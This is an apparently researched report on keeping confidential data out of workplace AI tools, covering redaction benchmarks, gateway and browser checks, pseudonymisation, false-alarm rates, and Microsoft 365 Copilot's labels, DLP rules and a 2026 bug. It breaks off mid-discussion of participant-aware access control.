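Brynjólfsson and colleagues built RedactionBench around this theory. It has 200 documents in 11 categories, including medical notes, contracts, emails, code and system logs. About half derive from real documents and the rest are synthetic. The team labelled each piece of sensitive text by hand as mandatory, if a redactor should always remove it, or contextual, if that depends on the circumstances. In a line about a car, for instance, the vehicle identification number and the licence plate are mandatory,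 while "2015 Nissan Rogue" is contextual.

The benchmark's R-Score runs from 0 to 1. Put simply, it is the number of mandatory items the redactor covered, divided by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties for false alarms and badly placed boundaries. If a document has ten mandatory items and a model covers all ten but raises four ordinary false alarms, it scores 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. A model that covers seven and raises no false alarms scores 0.70. The scores are almost the same, but the second model missed three mandatory items, which is a big difference for an organisation worried about leaks.

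The team tested 35 models. The table gives average scores for the best large model and three others.

| Model | All 200 documents | Legal documents | System logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Best model of the GLiNER family | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

GLiNER models are small NER models that accept a list of categories from the user. The other two large models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1, scored 0.59 and 0.56 overall, about the same as Privacy Filter. Privacy Filter did better than Claude on legal documents. Its low overall score comes largely from logs and similar files, which contain little ordinary prose. The test predates the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may do better.

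None of these scores measures how well a model judges confidentiality. By design, RedactionBench's R-Score stays the same, with minor exceptions, whether a model masks a contextual item cleanly or leaves it alone. For code, the benchmark also assumes that somebody has already dealt with any trade secrets. The other studies, including OpenAI's own tests, looked for personal data and similar items in a fixed list of types. None of these tests therefore checked whether software can recognise an unannounced office closure.

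### What 85 people agreed on

To see whether their labels matched ordinary judgement, Brynjólfsson and colleagues recruited 85 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person decided what to mask in passages of up to 25 lines from 10 or 11 documents, and could scroll through the rest of each document for context. The study left out code, logs and similar files, which take specialist knowledge to judge.

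Participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They masked 47.7% of the contextual items, but the labels allow either choice for these, so this figure isn't an error rate. Participants largely agreed with the benchmark's makers on what was clearly sensitive or clearly harmless, and were divided over the items in between.

The study suggests that the average was near 50% because people followed different policies, not because everyone was unsure. Some participants masked nearly every contextual item and others hardly any. Two participants picked at random disagreed on about 33% of contextual items, compared with 18% of mandatory ones. If everyone had decided by coin toss, they would have disagreed on half.

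Because of this disagreement, even a detector that copied one participant perfectly would be wrong about a third of contextual items by another participant's judgment. More training data wouldn't fix this, because the people labelling it would disagree too. A setting halfway between the two groups would leak information that cautious staff want to protect and block text that others consider harmless.

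Recall and precision are also less meaningful for such text. They assume that somebody knows the right answer for each item, as with a card number. For a remark about a colleague's workload, they measure only how often the software agrees with whoever labelled the test.

The participants were unfamiliar with the documents, which probably made them disagree more. Employees who know that the Rotterdam closure is still secret don't have to guess, and staff at a firm with clear rules might agree much more often. The study didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason for an organisation to write down its policy before it chooses software. A useful policy would name the confidential subjects, the people who may see them and the date each stops being secret. Software can then apply the policy, and the organisation can measure how often the software makes mistakes.

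Human review doesn't fully replace such a policy. Participants missed about one mandatory item in ten, even in short passages that they had been told to check. The software's suggestions also seem to affect reviewers, so a reviewer who checks them isn't an entirely independent judge of the text. Some participants started from a passage that already contained a mixture of good and bad redactions, and those who started with better redactions tended to finish with better scores. The correlation was weak (0.16) but very unlikely to be due to chance.

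## Where checks are placed and what they do

The analyst's draft passes through several systems on its way from the laptop to the model, and an organisation can put a check in any of them. The choice determines which AI tools the check covers, because a detector can check only the text that reaches it. It also limits what the organisation can do about a match, because a check at the provider's end receives the text only after it has left the company.

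### Five places for a check

| Place | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Browser** (an extension or a managed browser) | Text and files that staff put into web chatbots, and often the account they use | Desktop apps, coding agents, other browsers and personal devices |
| **Laptop** (software on the computer) | Copying, files and programs, including agents and models that run locally | Personal phones and computers, and agents that run in the cloud |
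| **Company network** (a server that staff's web traffic passes through) | Traffic from any program, if the company can decrypt it | Devices that connect some other way, and models that run locally |
| **Gateway** | Whole prompts and answers from the tools that use it | Anything that goes straight to an AI service |
| **Provider's own service** | Every prompt in the employer's business account, from any device | Staff's personal accounts, which the employer doesn't control |

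The browser is a good place to warn employees, because they are looking at the page and haven't yet sent the text. Cyberhaven's browser extension also detects which account someone has signed in with, so a rule could allow the company's ChatGPT account and block a personal one on the same site. But browser checks miss coding agents, which read files and contact the model directly, without a web page.

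Network checks cover more programs but give less information about each one. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of AI tools that employees use without approval, point out that the network shows only an encrypted connection, often to a delivery service that many unrelated websites share, and not which program opened it. A company can install its own certificate on its laptops so that a server can decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt their traffic. However, some programs reject the substitute certificate, and the check misses laptops used at home unless software on them sends their traffic through the company's server.

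Software on the laptop can match network traffic to a program, but an AI agent is hard to tell from an ordinary program because both may hold a connection to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis built a Windows tool, Agent Detector, that checks a program's behaviour and also which AI service it contacts, how it is configured and what is installed. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, running each five times on one computer. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every ordinary program built to behave like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and found every agent in most runs.

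Agent Detector can miss agents because it scans only once an hour, and Windows may keep the name of a contacted service for only one to five minutes. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. Agent Detector also never reads content, so it can detect that an unapproved agent is running but not that the agent has sent out a contract.

A gateway receives the full text, but only from tools that send their prompts through it. Most agents have a setting for the address they send prompts to. A company can set this to its gateway, but a developer can just as easily change it to an outside relay.

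AI providers also receive prompts from personal accounts and phones. They don't know what an employer considers secret, but they can warn users in general terms. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that Gemini was the only assistant with a prominent warning in its consumer interface against entering confidential information. If an analyst photographs a confidential draft with a personal phone and uploads the picture over a mobile connection, such a warning may be the only remaining safeguard.

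### PayPal's gateway

Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe the gateway that the payments company PayPal runs for its staff and applications. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day. A request that needs DLP goes through these steps:

1. A developer's tool or an application sends a prompt with an internal PayPal credential. The gateway holds the whole prompt while it checks who is asking and whether they may use the model.
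2. The gateway screens the prompt with pattern rules and a detection model that uses the surrounding context. PayPal hosts the model itself, so the text is still inside the company.
3. The gateway applies the policy for that use case. The strictest policy blocks any request that contains sensitive data. A less strict one redacts the sensitive words by masking or removing them. The least strict pseudonymises them, which means replacing each value with a realistic stand-in of the same format.
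4. If the check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.
5. If the request may go ahead, the gateway sends the provider the altered prompt, using a provider credential that the application never holds.
6. If it has pseudonymised the prompt, it puts the original values back into the answer. It keeps those values only for the duration of the request.

PayPal applies DLP only where a use case's data classification requires it. If a team has classed its application as low-risk and somebody pastes in a customer's details, the details go to the provider unchecked. Protection therefore depends as much on the classification, which people make before any prompt arrives, as on the detector.

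Separate policies make sense because the same mistake does more harm in some applications than in others. A customer-service assistant needs a name to write a polite reply, so blocking every message that contains one would make the assistant useless. A tool that summarises technical manuals has no reason to receive card numbers, so its owners can block them with little disruption.

Refusing to send a request when the check fails protects the data, but if the detection model crashes, every application that depends on it stops until somebody repairs the model. PayPal made the opposite choice for usage statistics, so traffic continues when their collection fails. The difference is reasonable because PayPal can tolerate missing statistics but can't recall a prompt once it has been sent.

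Keeping providers' keys away from applications makes the gateway harder to bypass, because a team can't call a provider on PayPal's account without a key. It also concentrates risk in the gateway, which Sasidharan and colleagues call a high-value target because it brokers credentials for every provider.

PayPal's voice support takes a separate route through the gateway, which forwards audio as it arrives. The check on whole prompts presumably doesn't cover a card number that a customer reads out during a call.

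Sasidharan and colleagues warn that detection accuracy varies by type of data, and that DLP reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. They publish no error rates for the detector. In their speed test, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, but the test covered steps such as authentication and did not include content inspection.

Other measurements suggest that inspection is fast enough for short texts. Yashwant and colleagues tested redaction on 523-character résumés and found median times from 0.2 to 38 milliseconds, depending on the design, while the model call took about nine seconds. If the time grew in proportion to length, the slowest design would need about 20 seconds for a 300,000-character contract, which a user would notice.

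### One customer message, masked and pseudonymised

Suppose a company waives a fee for customers aged 65 and over, and uses an outside model to draft replies. In December 2026 a customer writes, "I am Maria Lopez, born on 14 March 1961. Do I get the fee waiver?" She is 65, so the answer is yes. The table shows what happens to her message under each treatment.

| Stage | Masking | Pseudonymisation |
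|---|---|---|
| Text the provider receives | I am PERSON-1, born on DATE-1. Do I get the fee waiver? | I am Joan Reyes, born on 22 July 1974. Do I get the fee waiver? |
| Draft from the model | Dear PERSON-1, we need your date of birth to check whether you qualify. | Dear Joan Reyes, you were born on 22 July 1974, so you are 52 and do not qualify. |
| Draft after the company processes it | Unchanged, so somebody has to fill in the name | Dear Maria Lopez, you were born on 14 March 1961, so you are 52 and do not qualify. |

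Sasidharan and colleagues use the age rule to show the drawback of masking, because a model can't apply the rule to a hidden date. They recommend pseudonymisation for conversations because it preserves the format of each value. The format is usually enough for a name, and the restored greeting in the right-hand column reads naturally. But the model needs the actual date of birth to apply the age rule. With a substitute date in the same format, it gives the customer a confident wrong answer, whereas with masking it would have asked an unhelpful question.

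One solution is for the company's own software to calculate the person's age and replace the date of birth with "aged 65 or over", which reveals much less to the provider. Keeping only the birth year, a common compromise, doesn't work here because somebody born in 1961 could be 64 or 65 in December 2026. An organisation therefore has to decide what information the model needs for each task, and a general-purpose detector can't make that decision.

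Placeholders work better if they show which mentions refer to the same person. Yashwant and colleagues number theirs, so that a model can distinguish the job applicant from the referee and a company can keep a list linking each number to a name. Numbered placeholders are therefore also a form of pseudonymisation, though readers can see that the names have been replaced. However, the numbering relies on literal matching. The applicant's full name gets the same number each time, regardless of capitalisation, but the first name alone gets a different one, so a model reading the masked résumé could mistake one applicant for two people.

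### SurrogateShield's measurements

SurrogateShield is a program that runs on the user's own device, finds personal data in a question, replaces it with realistic invented values and restores the originals in the answer. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) compared this kind of replacement with masking.

The model may not repeat a stand-in exactly, which makes it harder to restore the original. If "Ashley Wise" has replaced "Sarah Mitchell", the program first looks for the full stand-in. It looks for "Ashley" or "Wise" alone, and then for near matches, only if the full stand-in is missing. Running these later searches every time would change "Ashley County" to "Sarah County" in an answer that also mentions "Ashley Wise".

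Follow-up questions can also expose real values, because an application usually resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new question. A tool that cleans only the latest message would send the real names from earlier ones. SurrogateShield keeps two versions of the conversation, one with real values to show the user and one with stand-ins to send to the provider.

Jathanna tested the program on 1,124 synthetic questions and used BERTScore to measure how close each altered question was in meaning to the original. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model, and identical texts score 100%. Questions with stand-ins averaged 94.85%, compared with 81.59% for questions that Presidio had masked with labels such as "person".

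The measure compares questions, though, and pseudonymisation is meant to get good answers. In the fee-waiver example, a question with a false date of birth would probably score higher than one with a hidden date, even though it led to the worse reply. The 13-point gap is good evidence that stand-ins make prompts look more natural, but Jathanna leaves a direct test of answer quality to future work.

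Jathanna also asked the model Claude Haiku to recover the original data, telling it that a privacy tool was in use and what types of data the tool replaced. The model recovered three of 196 values, a name and two places, from the masked questions and none from the questions with stand-ins. This difference is too small to show that stand-ins are safer. If the two methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would come from the same method about one time in four.

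For some questions, SurrogateShield deliberately sends almost the real data. If a user asks which pharmacies are open near a street address, a false address in another city would make the answer useless, so the program only changes the house number by two to eight. The provider still learns the street and town, so Jathanna's claim that no real personal data leaves the device is too strong. The program does replace the whole address when the message mentions subjects such as HIV, abortion or domestic violence.

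Stand-ins can't hide a person whose circumstances identify them. Jathanna gives the example of the only radiologist at a named regional hospital asking about a patient with a rare condition.

SurrogateShield added about 26 milliseconds to each question, 2.4 more than Presidio. It can also cause a problem when an organisation uses several checks in a row. Its invented card numbers pass the Luhn check, so a later network scanner would treat them as real and might block the prompt.

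### The arithmetic of false alarms

Whichever action a company chooses, its software will sometimes take it by mistake. Suppose staff send 100,000 prompts a day and, as in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 1% are sensitive and recall is 90%. The first row of the table uses that example's false-alarm rate of 5%, and the second uses 0.5%.

| Harmless prompts flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Share correct | Sensitive prompts missed |
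|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 1,395 | 65% | 100 |

At three minutes per alert, the first detector would need about 37 full-time reviewers and the second about nine. In a company with 5,000 staff, the first would interrupt each employee with a false alert about once a working day, and the second about once a fortnight.

Both detectors miss the same 100 sensitive prompts. If a more sensitive setting raised recall from 90% to 95% but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 5%, it would catch 50 more sensitive prompts a day and produce 4,455 more false alarms, or about 89 for each extra catch.

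These rates are not unusually pessimistic. Regular expressions alone flagged half of the harmless business prompts. Desai and colleagues' full SafeGPT system flagged 22 of the 28 (78.6%) and found no more of the sensitive ones. At those rates, fewer than 1% of the alerts on the 100,000 prompts would be correct. The 28 harmless prompts came from areas such as healthcare and finance, where mistakes are likely, so the system would probably do better on ordinary office text. Desai and colleagues describe the result as a deliberate preference for blocking too much.

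The harm from a false alarm depends on what the check does in response. A mistaken block stops somebody's work, and a mistaken redaction removes a word the model may have needed. Mistakenly replacing a harmless name with another does little damage, because the software restores the original in the answer. An organisation can therefore use a more sensitive setting for pseudonymising names than for blocking requests.

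### Warnings and overrides

SafeGPT blocks high-risk prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones and automatically redacts low-risk items. Desai and colleagues illustrate blocking with a developer who pastes an error report containing a live key. The system blocks the prompt and explains why, the developer replaces the key with a dummy value, and the model then helps to find the fault. The model never needed the real key, so the block delays the developer by a few seconds.

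Warnings suit text whose sensitivity depends on something the software doesn't know. If an analyst pastes in the company's results an hour after publication, a detector may still flag them, and the analyst can correctly override the warning. But the analyst also wants to finish the task, so a warning leaves the decision to the person with the strongest reason to click "send". In the example of 100,000 prompts, if staff ignored a third of the correct warnings, they would send 300 more sensitive prompts each day, raising the total from 100 to 400.

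Recording the reason for each override helps a company find bad rules. But if staff override 95% of a rule's warnings, the rule may be badly written, or staff may have stopped reading the warnings. The company has to review a sample of the prompts to find out which.

There is little controlled evidence that warnings change what employees send. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, observed ten computer science students using a simulated ChatGPT to summarise texts, search long documents and draft emails. The materials contained invented personal details, and the researchers didn't reveal that the study was about privacy until it was over.

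In the second of two sessions, a panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing details such as names, addresses or dates of birth. It listed each item and offered to remove it, replace it with a false value or make it more general. Students could ignore the panel and send the message anyway. The researchers left health and financial details out of the panel to see whether students would protect them without help.

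In the first session, without the panel, the students focused on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. When they had the panel, they took more steps to protect information, both through it and by editing text themselves. Nezhad and colleagues also describe an earlier tool, Rescriber, whose users tended to generalize details when the chatbot needed the context and delete them when it didn't.

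The study supports the idea that a warning at the moment of sending gets people to think about what they are sharing. It can't show how large the effect is, because every student used the chatbot without the panel first, and practice or a growing suspicion of what the study was about could account for some of the change. Two sessions also can't show whether people keep reading a warning they have seen every day for a year. A company could get better evidence by showing a new warning to a randomly chosen half of its staff, logging matches silently for the other half, and comparing how many sensitive prompts each group sent.

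A warning can also be about the tool instead of the text. When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice and records that the user acknowledged it, but doesn't stop the agent.

### Bans and the tools people use instead

*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of employees who use ChatGPT at work, supports the Cloud Security Alliance's objection to bans. It predicts that people will get round a ban by switching to other chatbots that their company has not vetted. Participants generally knew little about how ChatGPT processes their input, although workplace policies helped somewhat. The study recommends training people to distinguish low-risk from high-risk uses.

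*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom admitted secretly using generative AI at companies that prohibited it. They were unwilling to give up a productivity gain that mattered especially to them because of their disability. A participant at another company kept the official description of their AI use vague, fearing that more detail would lead to new restrictions. Strict rules can therefore leave a security team without the information it needs to improve them.

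Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which a ban leaves almost as much risk as doing nothing. The model's result depends on the figures its makers put in, so it is weaker evidence than the interviews. But the interviews come from a small group with an unusually strong reason to use AI. None of this work compares how much data leaked at similar companies with and without a ban.

A ban can also work on company computers and fail elsewhere. Blocking ChatGPT on a laptop stops an employee from pasting a document into it there, and many people won't bother to send the text to a phone for a minor task. The ban probably stops much casual use, while the most determined users move to where the company can't see them. An approved chatbot that does the job well gives both groups less reason to look for another.

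### The acting CISA director's uploads

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) blocked ChatGPT for most employees and offered DHSChat, an internal chatbot configured to keep prompts on federal networks. One employee with permission to use ChatGPT was Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a DHS agency that helps defend government networks.

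In January 2026 Politico reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's summary of the report, *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). DHS officials told Politico that security software had raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had caused any harm, but the outcome is not public.

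CISA gave a different account. *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* (Hansen) quotes the agency's statement that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". CISA said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had, and that the agency still blocks ChatGPT by default. If that date is right, uploads in August can't have caused the alerts that the officials described.

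Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala in February asking for records that could settle the matter, including the scope of the exception, a list of the uploaded files and the review's findings. He also asked whether anybody had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters (Axios, *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*, 2026), but the move doesn't show what the review concluded.

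Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) treats the case as an example of unapproved AI use, but the agency had approved the use. If the officials' account is accurate, the case is a better example of a badly limited exception. The software detected the uploads, but the first alert didn't prevent later ones.

An exception to a website ban doesn't have to exempt the user from checks on what they send there. The documents reportedly carried a fixed phrase that a simple pattern rule can find, so DHS could have blocked those files while still letting the director use ChatGPT.

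## Labels and permissions in workplace assistants

A workplace assistant can find the analyst's draft earnings release without anyone pasting it in. Whether the assistant uses the draft depends on the file's permissions, which determine who may open it, and on its sensitivity label. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that stays with a file or email and that software can read and act on.

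### How Copilot answers from company files

Microsoft 365 Copilot relies on an index that Microsoft builds before anyone asks a question. The indexing software converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search can then find a file that shares no words with the question. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a supplier's work also matches words such as "excited" and "amazed".

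One index covers the Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files and web pages in the company's SharePoint sites. Each user also has a personal index, which includes their mailbox and documents they write, comment on or share. When the analyst asks about margins, Copilot goes through these steps:

1. It searches the indexes and other Microsoft 365 data with the analyst's permissions, so the results include only items that the analyst can already open.
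2. It adds relevant passages to the question and sends the longer prompt to a language model.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. Copilot runs security and compliance checks on the answer and shows it to the analyst, usually with links to the sources.

The permission check comes before the model receives any text. This is much more dependable than telling the model to keep something secret, because the model can't repeat a file it never received. Recall and precision don't apply to the check, since it looks up a name on a list rather than judging what a text means. But if the list is wrong, the check can allow or block the wrong people.

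### What a label does and doesn't do

Employees can apply a label by hand, and software can apply one by default or after scanning a file. A label alone doesn't keep Copilot out of the file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check, before they promise the legal department anything, which rights the label grants and whether any DLP rule for Copilot refers to it.

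A label that encrypts a file can give a reader the right to view it (VIEW) without the right to copy text from it (EXTRACT). Copilot won't summarise a file for someone who lacks EXTRACT, though it may still link to it. The restriction also stops people from copying text by hand, which is inconvenient for documents that staff work on every day.

A DLP rule affects only Copilot. An administrator chooses one or more labels and tells Copilot not to process items with those labels. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because somebody gave a project group access three years ago. Without a rule, Copilot summarises the papers for the analyst on request. If a rule covers their label, Copilot leaves the papers out of its answers, but the analyst can still open every file.

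Microsoft's documentation sets out what the rule covers in Copilot, Copilot Chat, Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

| Item with a blocked label | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Office and PDF files in SharePoint or OneDrive | Yes |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files on a laptop or elsewhere | Yes, under a change scheduled for April and May 2026 |
| Emails sent since 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| Older emails | No |
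| Calendar invitations | No |
| Files that a user uploads into a prompt | No |

Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains why the rule didn't originally cover files on laptops. Copilot used to look up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. After the change, Word, Excel and PowerPoint read the label from the open file and pass it on.

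The gap for uploads is harder to defend. According to Microsoft, DLP checks only the text a user types into the prompt, not the contents of attached files. If Copilot won't answer an employee's question about a confidential file, the employee could therefore download the file and attach it when asking again. The rule is also available only with Microsoft's more expensive licences or an add-on, so some companies that pay for Copilot can't use it.

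Even when the rule works, a blocked file can still appear among the sources of an answer, and its title may reveal confidential information. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows the notice users see, which explains that Copilot left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. Somebody who asks whether the company is buying a particular rival can learn from that notice that restricted material on the subject exists.

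### CW1226324

On 3 February 2026 Microsoft reported in service alert CW1226324 that Copilot Chat was summarising some emails labelled confidential, although customers had set up DLP rules to exclude them. The Stack reports that Microsoft had identified a "code issue" and begun to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem. Few people noticed the alert until the news site BleepingComputer wrote about it two weeks later.

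The full fix took much longer than three hours:

- **21 January:** the start date that Microsoft later gave for the fault.
- **3 February:** the first alert.
- **10 February:** Microsoft reported that the fix was rolling out.
- **18 February:** Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users.
- **19 February:** some users had confirmed that the fix worked, and Microsoft expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.
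- **20 February:** the fix had reached most affected customers, according to TechInformed.

The fault affected only emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said in its alert that a code issue let Copilot pick up items from them despite the items' labels, but did not explain why other folders were unaffected. One guess is that Copilot fetched mail from these two folders through separate code that skipped the label check. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder before release should have been an obvious step.

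Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The company described the emails as written by the user and stored in the desktop version of Outlook. It also said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the content.

The first part of this defence is reasonable. Nobody could use the fault to read a colleague's mailbox, and most people already know what they wrote in their own emails. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that Copilot presumably had access to whole threads in the two folders, including messages from other people.

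The claim that data protection policies remained intact is harder to accept, because the DLP rule existed to keep labelled emails out of Copilot, and Copilot processed them anyway. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros concedes that exposing a user's own drafts is arguably less serious, but says "a policy is a policy". If a company has promised a client that no AI system will process the client's documents, this processing breaks the promise even when the employee has the right to read the emails. A summary can also end up in a document or message that other people read.

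Encryption would have been a weak backup. Microsoft notes that the person who encrypts an item always keeps the EXTRACT right to it, so Copilot may return the item to that person even if the label forbids this for others. For a user's own sent emails, the DLP rule was often the only control keeping the text from the model.

Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect quoted by The Stack, argues that many executives think they have met their duty of care once a label is in place, but their protection is only as good as the provider's latest software update. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, told The Stack that the bug doesn't make labels or DLP rules a bad idea. Both are right, and a company that relies on the rule should keep testing it. One suitable test, described by Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, is to send a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then ask Copilot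 about it. When the rule works, Copilot answers that it has found a reference but can't disclose the content. Running this test on a schedule, with a labelled message in every mail folder, could have caught the bug on its first day.

Microsoft did not disclose when the faulty code went into use, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. It is also unclear what the date of 21 January refers to. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros gives it as the day customers first reported the problem, which would mean the fault began earlier. Microsoft didn't answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations or left them. Customers would have had trouble finding out for themselves, because Copilot's audit log doesn't contain the text of prompts and answers. An administrator has to retrieve that text separately, with the tools companies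 use to collect evidence for lawsuits.

### Files that too many people can open

Most of the ways Copilot can reveal a secret to the wrong colleague involve no bug. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February.

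In the sketch, Copilot works as designed, because somebody put the file where Brenda could open it. This is oversharing, which Microsoft calls one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Typical causes are sites open to the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. A link that works for everyone in the company is less dangerous than it looks because, according to Microsoft's documentation, it doesn't add the file to the company-wide index. The file enters a person's own index only after that person clicks the link.

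Someone opening one file a minute would need about 21 working days to get through 10,000 badly shared files, and few people would do that. Copilot searches the same files in seconds, even when the user asks about something else. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no numbers, and Zenity benefits commercially from concern about such leaks, but a leak of this kind requires only a careless permission and an ordinary question.

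Companies can correct the permissions or hide the files from search. Correcting permissions is the better remedy, because it also stops someone who finds the file by hand. With one SharePoint setting, an administrator can limit a site to a named group, which shuts out everyone else even if they have an old link or an earlier permission.

Hiding sites from search is quicker than correcting their permissions. In 2024 Microsoft offered a stopgap that limited company-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites, although people could still find their own files and content from sites they often visited. Administrators can also remove a single site, such as payroll, from Copilot's search, but this also removes it from ordinary search, which payroll staff use. A newer option hides a site from Copilot without changing its permissions. All of these measures require someone to know which sites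 hold sensitive files, and the Thales research suggests that many organisations don't.

### Files with the wrong label or none

A label rule checks only a file's label, not its text. If the rule blocks files labelled "Confidential" and an employee labels a redundancy plan "Internal", Copilot can use the plan for anyone who has permission to open it. The rule doesn't block unlabelled files either. Labelling the SharePoint site doesn't help, because its files don't inherit the site's label.

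Purview can recognise items such as card numbers, but for Copilot it applied that check only to the words typed into a prompt, not to the files Copilot found. Microsoft plans to close part of this gap with a new control, which it expects to release in January 2027. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports that the control will stop Cowork, an agent in Copilot, from using files and emails that software has already classified as sensitive in its answers, even if they have no label. The control will not catch anything the classifier fails to flag, and classifiers are much better at detecting card numbers than redundancy plans.

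The other approach is to label existing files. A SharePoint library can give files a default label, but files that nobody has edited since an administrator set the default remain unlabelled. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a new policy that labels these files too. Each organisation can have only one such policy, and it covers at most ten sites, so an organisation with hundreds would have to choose the ten that matter most. A default label is also a guess about how sensitive each file is.

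Labels also pass from old documents to new ones. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, a file that Copilot creates gets the highest label found among the data it used. In Kusenberg's test, a report on an invented acquisition was labelled "Highly Confidential" without anyone choosing a label. This is a sensible default, but the new label depends on the labels of the sources and not on what the new document contains, so if all the sources are labelled too low, the new document will be too.

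### A payroll total and a staffing list

Copilot can also reveal information that no single file contains. Suppose a company's legal department has four people. A budget report that all managers can open gives the department's total payroll as £318,000. A staffing list, open to the same managers, shows each person's job, and the salary for posts on the standard pay scale.

| Post | Salary on the staffing list |
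|---|---|
| Lawyer | £52,000 |
| Lawyer | £52,000 |
| Senior lawyer | £64,000 |
| Director | Not shown |

The company left out the director's salary on purpose. But a manager can ask Copilot what the director earns, and if it retrieves both files, the model can subtract:

£318,000 − £52,000 − £52,000 − £64,000 = £150,000

Every check allows this. The manager has permission to open both files. Each file is correctly labelled "Internal", so the DLP rule for "Confidential" items doesn't apply. If the manager asks for a written report, it is labelled "Internal" too, although it contains a named person's salary. The answer could also be wrong. If the payroll total includes the employer's pension contributions, the director earns less than £150,000, and Copilot may not mention this possibility.

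A manager could have done the same sum with a calculator, so the salary was never secret. But Copilot lets the manager get the answer by asking the question, without having to think of the sum, know that both files existed or find them.

Reviewing files one by one can't prevent this, because neither file reveals the secret on its own. Reviewing combinations is impractical, since 10,000 files make almost 50 million pairs, and some secrets can only be worked out from three files. It is more practical to pick the few facts that matter most and work backwards to the files that reveal them. The company could label the budget report "Confidential", which prevents the calculation but also stops Copilot from answering harmless questions about the budget. Or it could publish payroll totals only for larger groups. If the department had two unlisted salaries, a manager could work out only their sum,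 but each of those two people could subtract their own pay and learn the other's. With ten unlisted salaries, the total reveals little about anyone.

### When several people read the answer

Permission checks cover only the person who asks a question, but everyone in a group chat can read the answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks whether the person asking may copy text from a file, but not whether everyone else in the channel may open it. A finance manager who asks about a restricted forecast could reveal its contents to the whole channel. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off. But they can't use DLP rules to stop it from summarising labelled files, and it doesn't support information barriers, which separate staff who hold market-sensitive information from those who trade.

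Thirteen Microsoft researchers have proposed a stricter rule. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an assistant should use a file only if everyone involved in the interaction may open it. They call this participant-aware access control. If F(x) is the set of files that person x can open, an assistant that helps Alice write to Bob and Charlie may use only the files in all three sets:

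F(Alice) ∩ F(Bob) ∩ F(Charlie)

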